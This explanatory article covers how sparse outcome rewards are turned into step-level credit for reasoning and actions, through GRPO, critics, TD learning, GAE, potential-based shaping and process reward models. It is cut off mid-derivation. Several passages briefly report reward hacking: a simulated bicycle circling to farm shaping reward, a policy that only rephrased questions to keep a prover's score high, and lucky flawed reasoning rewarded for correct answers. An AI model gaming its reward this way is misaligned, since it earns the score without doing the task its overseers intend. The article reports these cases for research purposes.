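# Learning to judge reasoning from rare outcomes: how sparse rewards become dense feedback on thought

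## Why is it hard to learn how to think from results alone?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that high scores become more common. Researchers use it to teach language models mathematics and programming, and to teach robots to handle objects. Many of these systems now write out their reasoning before they answer or move. The score usually arrives only at the end and depends only on the result, so it provides very little information about which parts of the reasoning helped.

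A robot with a camera and one arm is told to put a cup in a cupboard. Before moving, it writes three thoughts: the cupboard door is shut and must be opened first, the cup should be held by the handle, and it should go on the lower shelf, where there is room. The arm then moves for half a minute, after which the robot receives one word, "success" or "failure". If the cup lies broken on the floor, the word "failure" doesn't show whether the robot misjudged the shelf, chose a bad grip, or reasoned well but let the cup slip.

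The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next word or movement. In practice, the policy is a large neural network, often a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The network generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *reasoning trace* is the text it generates before the robot acts. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the cup's final position.

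A *reward* is a number that scores what the robot did. An *outcome reward* scores only the result, giving 1 if the cup is in the cupboard and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* scores a step along the way, such as 0.2 for noticing that the door is shut. The outcome reward is *sparse* because it is zero until the last moment, and an unskilled robot usually gets zero then too. A *dense* reward scores nearly every step.

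The *value* of a situation is the final reward the robot can expect from that point if it keeps following its current policy. Suppose it notices the shut door in half of its attempts and then succeeds 60% of the time. In the other half, it writes that the door is open and succeeds only 40% of the time. Its overall success rate is 50%, so the value before the first thought is 0.5. Writing the correct thought raises the value to 0.6. That difference of +0.1 is the thought's *advantage*, or how much better the step is than what the policy would do on average at that point. Formally, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of situation s and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking step a there. The robot can't observe these numbers directly. A *critic* is a learned function that estimates them by predicting the outcome or scoring a step before the outcome arrives.

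### A thought as an action

The standard theory covers actions that change the world, but a written thought changes nothing in the kitchen. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) fit thoughts into the theory by splitting the learner's situation into the state of the environment (cup, door, arm) and a thought state, which for a language model is the text so far. At each moment the policy picks either a physical action or a thought action. A thought action earns zero reward and leaves the environment unchanged, but it moves the learner into a new thought state, where the same policy may behave differently.

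Hanna and Corrado give the example of a corridor of ten positions with a goal at one end. The untrained policy has two possible thought states, and it walks away from the goal in one and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the policy switches into the useful thought state and then walks. After four rounds, it does this only when it is far from the goal. After ten, it has stopped thinking, because every thought delays the reward and it can now walk the right way in either state. Hanna and Corrado also prove that a round of improvement will replace a physical action with a thought only if the value after the thought is higher than the value before it. A thought can therefore be valued by how much it raises expected success, and so can a movement. Their model assumes that the world doesn't change while the learner thinks, which is reasonable for a cup on a counter but not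 for a car in traffic.

Real robots do write such thoughts. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes a robot arm whose model restates the task, writes a plan, names the current subtask and picks a coarse direction such as "move left" before it outputs a movement. The model in *CoTinyVLA* (2026) writes a plan once per attempt and a short note before each burst of movement. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the words themselves. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) trained models on reasoning text and then let them act without writing any. On LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks, these models succeeded about 90% of the time, as did models that wrote everything out. With a real arm, writing the reasoning still gave the best results. So some of the gain comes from how training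 on reasoning text shapes the network, and that part can't be credited to any single thought.

### The credit assignment problem

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines credit assignment as the problem of determining which actions were responsible for a reward. *π\*0.6* (2025), an account by the robotics company Physical Intelligence of a vision-language-action model that improves with practice, gives the example of a robot using an espresso machine. If the robot makes the mistake of grasping the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle, the trouble appears later, when it struggles to insert the portafilter into the machine.

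Reasoning makes the problem harder, partly because it adds many tokens, and the only feedback on all of them may be a single bit at the end. The robot model that wrote out a plan and subtasks produced 350 tokens per time step, compared with 7 for the same kind of model without reasoning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports that a language model's reasoning trace runs from about 500 tokens for a grade-school problem to more than 30,000 for competition mathematics, and that models using tools over many turns routinely pass 100,000.

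Thoughts also have no direct effect on the environment. A camera can record the moment when the cup slips, but two attempts with different thoughts and identical movements leave the kitchen in the same state and earn the same reward. Even a complete log of thoughts and results may not show which thought is better. Zhang proves this with a construction that also applies to the robot. Suppose the robot uses a force sensor that the log omits, writes "grip hard" for every heavy cup and "grip lightly" for every light one, and always succeeds. In one possible world, a light grip would drop the heavy cups and a hard grip would do no harm. In another, a hard grip would crush the light cups and a light grip would hold every cup. "Grip hard" is the better thought on average in the first world and the worse one in the second, but both worlds produce the same log. Only trying the other grip in the same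 situation could tell them apart.

A model can also reason correctly and then act wrongly. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a reasoning VLA model on simulated tasks of the kind it had trained on. Its written plans were correct every time, and most failures came from the part of the network that produces movements. In one case the plan named the soup, but the gripper took the cream cheese. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes the same mismatch in more recent models. The reverse also happens. The arm from 2024 once mistook a hammer for a screwdriver in its reasoning, then reached competently for the hammer. An outcome reward is zero in both cases, whether the reasoning or the movement was at fault.

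### Equal credit for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the simplest training method in wide use, does not distinguish good thoughts from bad ones within a rollout. It came from the Chinese company DeepSeek and is related to an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which trains a critic alongside the policy. GRPO drops the critic, which saves the memory a second large network would need, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

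The policy attempts the same task several times. The average reward of this group serves as an estimate of the value at the start, and each rollout's advantage is its own reward minus that average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the group)

Training then changes the network's weights in the direction

average over rollouts of Aᵢ × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The last factor is the nudge to the weights that would make token aₜ more likely after the text and images sₜ that came before it. A rule of this form is a *policy gradient*. *DRACO* (2026) describes the advantage as a multiplier that makes the token more likely when positive, makes it less likely when negative, and has no effect when zero. A has a subscript for the rollout but none for the position t within it. Every token in a rollout therefore receives the same credit, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler, as *On the Policy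 Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) states in a theorem.

Let the robot try four times. The door is shut each time, but it has a push latch that springs open under pressure.

| Rollout | First thought | Thoughts on grip and shelf | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Door is shut, open it first (right) | Both right | Cup in cupboard | 1 | +0.5 |
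| 2 | Door is open (wrong) | Both right | Arm bumped the door, latch released, cup in cupboard | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Door is shut, open it first (right) | Both right | Cup slipped from the gripper | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Door is shut, open it first (right) | Chose the upper shelf, which was full | Cup fell | 0 | −0.5 |

The average reward is 0.5, so successes get +0.5 and failures −0.5. The false statement that the door is open therefore receives +0.5 on every token. The true statement appears three times and receives +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, a total of −0.5. After this update, the robot is more likely to begin with the mistake. Rollout 3 contained no reasoning error, but training makes every token in it less likely. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here only doubles the numbers to ±1.

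This was bad luck, which averages out over many groups. Mishra and colleagues point out that the return from a single rollout is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of how good a step was. With the success rates assumed earlier, the true advantage of the correct thought is 0.1, while individual results scatter around their mean by about 0.5. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the robot needs about 25 rollouts containing that thought just to reduce the noise to the size of the effect. But a trace has hundreds of thoughts, and few of them recur word for word.

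Learning is even harder when success is rare. If every rollout in a group fails, or every one succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. If a robot succeeds once in a hundred tries on average, about 85% of its groups of sixteen rollouts will contain only failures. Larger groups make this less likely and reduce the noise, but they still don't distinguish between tokens within a rollout. When Mishra and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, each update moved the weights along only about two independent directions, whether the group had two, four or eight rollouts.

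Still, the method works, at least where attempts are easy to generate and a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a training run with sixteen attempts per question and rewards only for a correct final answer and a prescribed format. Accuracy on a 2024 competition exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model began checking and revising its own work without being told to. Newer methods still build on GRPO, including *Self-Credit* (2026), which is for models that think, act and observe over many turns.

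Training on results alone rewards bad reasoning when it reaches a correct answer. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had a language model inspect mathematical solutions with correct answers and found faulty reasoning, such as guesses and skipped steps, in 20–40% of them. During reinforcement learning, accuracy climbed while the faulty share stayed near 30%. These lucky solutions were useful at first, when the model could produce few sound ones. When the researchers penalised them, early progress was slower but final accuracy was higher. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this kind of training "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt yields a single score, which training applies to every step, including the mistaken ones.

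### What a critic would add

GRPO produces equal credit because it compares the final reward with a single number, the estimated value at the start. A critic would also estimate the value at every point in between, so it could assign unequal credit even when the reward is sparse. In rollout 2, it might predict 0.5 at the start, 0.4 after the robot writes that the door is open, 0.4 after the thoughts about grip and shelf, and 0.9 when the latch springs. Each change in prediction is called a temporal-difference error. The false thought receives −0.1 even though the attempt succeeded, and the bump that opened the door receives most of the credit, +0.5. Physical Intelligence judges its robot's movements by whether they raise or lower the predicted value, so it can trace a failed insertion back to the grasp.

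Training the critic is difficult. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) observes that labels for individual steps are expensive, and that it is unclear what counts as a correct step, since a wrong one can help by ruling out a dead end. A critic trained on outcomes doesn't need those labels, but it has only the same ones and zeros to learn from. Its predictions also depend on the policy it evaluates. If the arm is bad at opening doors, the critic may give "open the door first" a low value even though it is the right thought.

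How can a learner build a critic that scores its thoughts from results that are rare and come only at the end? And when should we trust those scores, given that a policy in training will exploit any errors in them (reward hacking)?

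## How does a critic turn a final result into a verdict on each step?

The idea of scoring each step by the change in a critic's prediction comes from work on a simulated pole hinged to a cart. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, built a program that learned to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, used the same learner on a version where the only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track. They divided the positions and speeds of cart and pole into 162 regions, and the program had to learn which way to push in each.

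One part of the program, now usually called the *actor*, chose the pushes. The other, the *adaptive critic element*, learned to predict failure from the current region. Changes in its prediction gave the actor a score for every push, even though failures were rare. For example, if a failure counts as −1 and the prediction goes from −0.2 in one region to −0.6 in the next, the actor receives about −0.4 for the push in between, while the pole is still standing.

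In *Learning by State Recurrence Detection*, Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal later ran the actor ten times with the critic and ten times without it. After 100 trials, the actor alone kept the pole up for 1,578 steps on average, compared with 131,297 with the critic. Without the critic, the program learned only when it failed, and each failure counted against all the recent pushes, most heavily the last ones.

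### Two ways to fit the predictions

The prediction V(s) should equal the average final reward of attempts that pass through situation s. *Monte Carlo* learning waits for the result and moves every prediction in the attempt towards it:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [R − V(sₜ)]

R is the final reward, and α is a small learning rate, such as 0.1. Over many attempts, the prediction settles near the average result, because the average is the guess with the smallest mean squared error. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, that average is the probability of success.

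*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning moves each prediction towards the next one instead:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α δₜ

Here δₜ is the TD error and rₜ₊₁ is any reward that arrives right after the step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; the cup example will use γ = 1. Nothing follows the last step, so the prediction after it is zero and its target is the final result. Correcting one prediction with another is called *bootstrapping*.

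This can work even though both predictions are wrong early in training. Barto (1995) explains in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that the later prediction tends to be a little better because it is combined with any reward that arrived in the meantime.

Suppose a task has three situations in a row, every attempt succeeds, all predictions start at 0, and α is 0.5. After the first success, TD learning raises only the last prediction, to 0.5. The second success raises the middle prediction to 0.25, because the prediction after it is now 0.5. The third success raises the first prediction to 0.125. The effect of success moves back one step per attempt, a pattern that Barto compares with the activity of dopamine neurons in animals. That pace is very slow for a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens. Monte Carlo learning would have raised all three predictions to 0.5 after the first success.

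TD learning has a different advantage in that it combines evidence from separate attempts. Suppose the robot has held the cup in front of the open cupboard in 100 attempts and gone on to succeed in 80 of them. On its next attempt, it writes a new thought, "slide the cup along the counter first", reaches the same position, and then drops the cup. Monte Carlo learning would estimate the new thought's value at 0, because its only result is a failure. TD learning estimates about 0.8, because the thought led to a position from which the robot usually succeeds.

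Which estimate is better depends on whether the position really is the same. If the counter was dry, the failure was probably bad luck and 0.8 is about right. If sliding the cup made the counter wet, and the camera can't show this, the new thought did cause the failure and the TD estimate leaves out that evidence. This is the tradeoff between variance and bias. Monte Carlo targets are right on average but noisy, because each one includes all the luck in the rest of the attempt. TD targets are much less noisy, but they include any error in the next prediction.

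### One failed attempt, step by step

A trained critic follows one attempt to put the cup away. It predicts a 0.5 probability of success at the start, then 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 after the first, second and third thoughts. The arm then moves and the cup falls.

| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought: the door is shut, open it first | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Thought: use the upper shelf (which is full) | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
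| Thought: hold the cup by the handle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Movement: the cup falls | 0.3 | 0 (the result) | −0.3 |

The errors add up to −0.5, which is the result minus the first prediction. This has to happen, because each prediction in the middle enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus:

(0.7 − 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.7) + (0.3 − 0.3) + (0 − 0.3) = 0 − 0.5

This is a *telescoping sum*. GRPO would give every step the same −0.5 if half the attempts in the group succeeded. The critic gives the steps different scores that add up to −0.5 over the whole attempt, and the correct thought about the door gets a positive score.

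The sum of the errors doesn't show whether the critic divided credit fairly among the steps. A critic that predicted 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 would credit and blame different steps, but its errors would also total −0.5. This attempt's result didn't affect the critic's judgments of the three thoughts. If the cup had landed safely on the shelf, the first three errors would have been the same, and only the last would have changed, from −0.3 to +0.7. The −0.4 for the upper shelf comes from other attempts, in which the robot chose a full shelf and usually failed. So a critic spreads one result over the steps, and any information it adds beyond that result must come from another source.

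The new result helps train the critic for next time. With α = 0.1, Monte Carlo learning lowers all four predictions, to 0.45, 0.63, 0.27 and 0.27. TD learning changes them to 0.52, 0.66, 0.3 and 0.27. It raises the first prediction despite the failure, because the critic had rated the next situation higher.

Written thoughts are convenient to score this way because the next situation is always the old text plus the new thought, with no chance involved. If the predictions are accurate, a thought's TD error therefore equals its advantage. For movements, the two are equal only on average, because the same movement can end well or badly. The −0.3 in the last row could reflect a poor movement or bad luck.

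### How far to trust the critic

The actor can use the TD error directly, instead of the single advantage that GRPO assigns to a whole rollout. The weights then move in the direction δₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), so a step becomes more likely if things went better right after it than the critic predicted. But if the critic is wrong about the next situation, the policy learns the mistake.

*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) softens this by also counting the later TD errors, with weights that shrink the further away they are:

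Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 only the immediate TD error counts. At λ = 1, with a single reward at the end and γ = 1, the sum telescopes again and leaves R − V(sₜ), the final result minus the prediction before the step. The failed attempt comes out like this:

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door is shut, open it first | +0.2 | −0.04 | −0.5 |
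| Use the upper shelf | −0.4 | −0.48 | −0.7 |
| Hold the cup by the handle | 0 | −0.15 | −0.3 |
| Movement | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

With λ = 1, the good thought about the door again gets the blame for what came after it, but this noise averages out over many attempts. A bad critic can't push the policy in the wrong direction, because the prediction V(sₜ) now serves only as a *baseline*, a number to compare the result with, which the robot computes before choosing the step. Subtracting such a number leaves the average update unchanged because its effects on the push towards each possible step cancel out.

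Sutton and Barto's textbook reserves the word "critic" for predictions used in bootstrapping, because "only through bootstrapping do we introduce bias" (quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*). When a critic judges thoughts, setting λ near 1 keeps the policy safe from the critic's errors but gives it little of the critic's step-by-step judgement in any one attempt. With λ near 0, the policy gets all of that judgement, including the mistakes.

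### Bonuses that leave the goal alone

A designer could also skip the critic and write a dense reward by hand, but this went wrong in one well-known case. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm's 1998 account of training a learner to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

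In Klassen's smaller, numerical version, the bicycle moves along a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back now give a total of (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so by repeating them the bicycle can eventually collect more than 100. The cup robot could do the same if it received 0.2 each time it wrote that the door was shut.

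Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every situation a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the change in potential to the reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rises by 3 with each position, a step forward earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses 3. The two cancel, so going forward and back still gives a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus. Likewise, a robot that writes the same true sentence twice earns no bonus the second time if the repetition leaves the potential unchanged.

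The proof is another telescoping sum. Over an attempt that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T, the bonuses add up to

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect where it starts, so the bonus changes every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The same reasoning works from any later situation. If Q(s, a) is the expected reward after step a, the bonus turns it into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every available step, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen points out that this holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

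The potential must be zero at the end, which is easy to forget. Otherwise, the robot could start at a potential of 0.5, stop with the cup beside the cupboard at 0.9, and gain 0.4 without putting anything away.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other form of added reward can change the best policy in some task. Some later methods make such assumptions. For example, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) prove in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* that their robot reward does not change the best policy when each action has a fixed effect.

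Ng and colleagues suggested using the value function of the best policy as the potential Φ. The best step in each situation then has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse step has a negative one, so the learner no longer has to look ahead. Anyone who had this function would already have solved the task, so the obvious substitute is a critic. Using the critic's estimate V as Φ makes the shaped reward r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the TD error.

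The theorem applies to a learner that maximises the *sum* of its shaped rewards, so it doesn't show that training on individual TD errors can't corrupt the policy. Suppose the potential undervalues the situation after a good thought by 0.3. The reward for that thought is then 0.3 too low, and the rewards for the steps after it add up to 0.3 too much. An actor with λ = 0 judges the thought by the first TD error alone, so it misses the later correction. With λ = 1, the actor counts the full correction and is left with the final result minus a baseline. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the critic has the least influence on individual steps.

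The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several standard algorithms, shaping with a fixed potential produces the same updates as starting the value estimates at that potential, which may speed learning or slow it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that shaping's usefulness depends on the learner's initial estimates and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can change how useful it is.

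### When the critic is still learning

The argument so far assumed a fixed potential, but a critic's ratings change during training. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) identified this assumption as a limitation of the earlier proofs. Suppose the robot enters a situation that the critic rates at 0.7, and 0.7 is added to its score. Before the next step, an update lowers the rating to 0.4. If the next score subtracts 0.4 instead of 0.7, the robot keeps an unearned 0.3. Devlin and Kudenko showed that potentials can change over time without altering the best policy, as long as the learner later subtracts the same number it added. Scoring a whole attempt with one frozen copy of the critic meets this condition.

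The critic may also fail to converge, because it now learns from rewards that depend on its own predictions. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues studied this loop in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), using the learner's current value estimate, multiplied by a strength η, as the potential. They prove that when the learner stores a separate number for every situation and action, learning converges and preserves the ranking of actions as long as η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For a common discount factor of γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. With γ = 1, as in the cup example, the limit is zero, so the proof covers no positive η.

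Their experiments used strengths far beyond that limit. Across 40 Atari video games, with a neural network in place of the table, a strength of about 2 gave the best overall results, and learning was faster than without shaping. The condition in the proof is sufficient but not necessary, so these results don't contradict it, though nobody has shown that the method must work in this setting. Adamczyk and colleagues also prove that no fixed potential would reproduce the updates of their changing one, so Wiewiora's comparison with a head start no longer applies.

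A frozen critic also goes out of date as the policy improves. Once the robot has learned to open doors, an old critic will still give "open the door first" a low score. Barto notes that the theory of prediction treats the policy as fixed, although the purpose is to change it. In practice, the critic and the policy learn together. If the critic is a neural network, correcting one prediction also shifts others. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, lists among the common pitfalls the belief that convergence proofs for tables also hold for such networks.

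### Reward models as value functions

Many language models already train against a network that could do a critic's job. A *reward model* scores a complete response, as a stand-in for human judgement. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and the usual loss is

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network produces a score after every token, but this loss uses only the last one, so the earlier scores are mostly noise.

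Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two penalties. Write rₖ for the score after token k and r_K for the final score:

(rₖ − r_K)² pulls each score towards the final one

(rₖ − rₖ₊₁)² pulls each score towards the next one

These are the Monte Carlo and TD targets, with the model's own final score in place of the reward. Training adjusts only the earlier score and holds the later one fixed as the target. Nikulkov proves that the ideal solution to either penalty is the expected final score given the text so far, which is by definition a value function. The change in score from one token to the next is then a TD error.

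One test showed the models only the first half of two responses and asked which response was better. An ordinary reward model with 32 billion parameters was right 60.1% of the time, and the new version 88.9%. Accuracy on complete responses stayed the same, at about 93.5%. In a smaller model, the Monte Carlo penalty alone reached 77.9% on the half responses. The TD penalty alone reached 82.1%, but only at a weight that lowered accuracy on complete responses by about one point. Using both penalties with small weights gave 84.7% and barely lowered that accuracy. When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers and wrote 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

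The model also replaced the separate critic in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO was adapted from. It did both jobs without further training, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the trained policy scored about as well as with a normal critic. This result is limited evidence for the token-level scores because Nikulkov ran PPO with λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline and its errors add noise to the policy's updates without biasing them.

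The scores aren't exact expectations of the final score either. High intermediate scores tended to be followed by even higher final scores, so the model wasn't fully using the available text. The model is also trained to predict its own final score, so if it overrates confident answers, successful training will teach it to predict those inflated scores from the first sentence.

How well the critic finds mistakes in reasoning depends heavily on the attempts it learned from. Nikulkov tested an eight-billion-parameter version on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. It scored 23.7 out of 100 after training on general preference data, and 44.9 after training on mathematical solutions labelled only for whether the final answer was correct. A model of similar size trained on labels for individual steps scored 73.5.

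## How can written reasoning steps be scored when only the final answer is checked?

The first critic models for written reasoning learned from human labels. Uesato and colleagues in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023, had annotators mark the wrong steps in mathematical solutions. A network that learns to score each step is a *process reward model* (PRM), while an *outcome reward model* scores only the finished solution. Uesato's team found that the two worked about equally well on grade-school problems, but Lightman's team found that step labels worked clearly better on harder ones. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that the usual label is the position of the first mistake, because it is unclear what would make a later step "correct" once it builds on an error.

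It is expensive to hire people who can find the first mistake in a competition-level solution, and a policy keeps making new mistakes as it trains. Checking a final answer with a program costs almost nothing. Researchers therefore began to derive step scores from final answers, which requires an assumption about how good steps relate to right answers.

### Finishing the solution many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To measure this, they cut a solution off after the step and had a language model, the *completer*, finish it N times. The *soft* label is the share of completions that succeed:

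soft label = (number of correct completions) / N

The *hard* label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 if none does.

Suppose a coat costs $40 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. A model writes three steps, and the completer continues eight times from each:

| Step | Correct completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the original price p | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
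| The discount leaves 80%, so 0.8p = 40 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| So p = 0.8 × 40 = 32 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate of value, based on eight completions from the same point. Its fall of 0.625 identifies the third step, where the model multiplied instead of dividing, as the mistake. The hard label still marks that step as correct, because in one completion the model noticed that a discount can't raise the price of a coat and started again. If the true chance of recovery is exactly one in eight, all eight completions fail, and the hard label marks the step as wrong, only about a third of the time.

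Eight completions are also a small sample, so when the true value is 0.75, the soft label is typically off by about 0.15. A drop from six successes to five could easily be chance, but a drop from six to one is unlikely to be.

Wang and colleagues checked the labels against their own annotations of 160 steps from grade-school solutions. With a large completer and N = 4, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, because a single lucky recovery became more likely. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human annotations. Critics trained on the two label types performed about equally well, and the researchers used hard labels for convenience.

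Once trained, the critic predicts the label of each step in a solution without needing any completions. In the main test, a 67-billion-parameter model generated 256 solutions to each problem, and the critic picked the one whose lowest-scoring step scored highest. This *best-of-N* selection answered 47.0% of 500 competition problems correctly, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for a majority vote. Reinforcement learning with the critic's rewards raised a smaller model's accuracy from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using the outcome model's rewards.

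These gains are modest, but the critic's scores do respond to individual mistakes. In an exam question about an arithmetic sequence, one solution gave the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d. The step score fell from 0.99 to 0.53 at that line and to 0.38 later. The outcome model gave this wrong solution 0.84, higher than the 0.73 it gave a correct one.

The label also depends on how capable the completer is. An excellent completer would correct the mistake about the coat every time, so the step would look harmless, while a very poor one would fail from every point, so even a perfect start would look bad.

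### Measuring progress with a different policy

By 2024, automatic step labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued against scoring a step by the success rate after it, because that rate also reflects all the steps before it. This causes problems in *beam search*, where a model extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only those with the highest scores. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position can displace one that raises it by 0.20 from a weaker position. Setlur and colleagues therefore score a step by how much it changes the chance of success, which is called the step's advantage.

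It also matters whose success rate changes. Policy-gradient training already weights each step by Q^π, the reward that the current policy π can expect after taking it. Adding α times the policy's own advantage gives

Q^π + αA^π = (1 + α)Q^π − αV^π

The last term is a baseline, so on average the update equals the ordinary one multiplied by 1 + α. Such a critic may reduce noise, but it pushes the policy in the same direction as the outcomes alone would.

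To bring in new information, Setlur and colleagues measure progress under a separate policy μ, which they call the *prover*. The score of a step becomes

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

where A^μ is the change in the prover's success rate. They call a critic that predicts this change a *process advantage verifier*. The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak, because one that always succeeds and one that always fails both give every step an advantage of about zero.

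A convenient prover is the policy itself with K tries, of which an outcome checker keeps the best. If the policy succeeds with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − Q)^K

A step might raise the policy's chance of solving a hard problem from 5% to 10%. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from about 19% to 34%, a gain about three times as large. On an easier problem, a step might raise the policy's chance from 40% to 60%. With K = 32, the prover almost always succeeds both before and after that step, so the step's score is close to zero.

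Setlur and colleagues prove that a policy can improve more in one update when the prover distinguishes sharply between the steps the policy might take, as long as the two don't disagree too much about which steps are good. The prover can be a weaker problem-solver than the policy. In beam search with a 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using the larger model as its own prover. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover gave the best results for both policies tested, which had 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The trained policies scored more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards and learned about six times as fast.

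When the reward was a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in that rate, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. Rephrasing left the prover as likely to succeed as before, so the policy earned a high score without making progress.

The method still needs completions from the middle of solutions to train the verifier, but the prover now writes them. Setlur and colleagues got better results from sampling more solutions when the budget was small, and from completing each prefix more often when it was large.

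### Scores from the ratio of two language models

Generating completions takes a lot of computation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that labelling a ten-step solution in the *Math-Shepherd* setting requires 80 further solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several ways to avoid step labels, including estimating them from whether the final answer was correct. Yuan and colleagues train an outcome reward model in a special form that produces step scores without further training.

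Their method uses two copies of a language model. One copy, π_ref, stays fixed. Training adjusts the other, π_θ, so that the quantity

r(y) = β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)]

is high for correct solutions y and low for wrong ones. The constant β was 0.05 in their experiments. One suitable loss treats σ(r(y)) as the predicted probability that the solution is correct and penalises wrong predictions, just as for an ordinary classifier.

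A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so every token contributes its own term:

rₜ = β log [π_θ(yₜ | y₍<t₎) / π_ref(yₜ | y₍<t₎)]

Here y₍<t₎ is the text before token t. If the fixed copy gives the next token a probability of 0.2 and the trained copy gives it 0.4, the token scores about +0.03. If the trained copy instead gives it 0.02, the score is about −0.12.

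Any total can be cut into pieces, and the pieces need not mean anything. Yuan and colleagues prove that these do. Let qₜ be the sum of the scores up to token t, and imagine the fixed copy finishing the text from there in every possible way. For each completion, e^(r/β) is simply the probability ratio π_θ/π_ref for the whole text. It is the ratio for the text so far, e^(qₜ/β), times the ratio for the rest. Averaged over what the fixed copy would write, the ratio for the rest is exactly 1, because the average just adds up the trained copy's probabilities. This leaves

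qₜ = β log E[e^(r(y)/β)]

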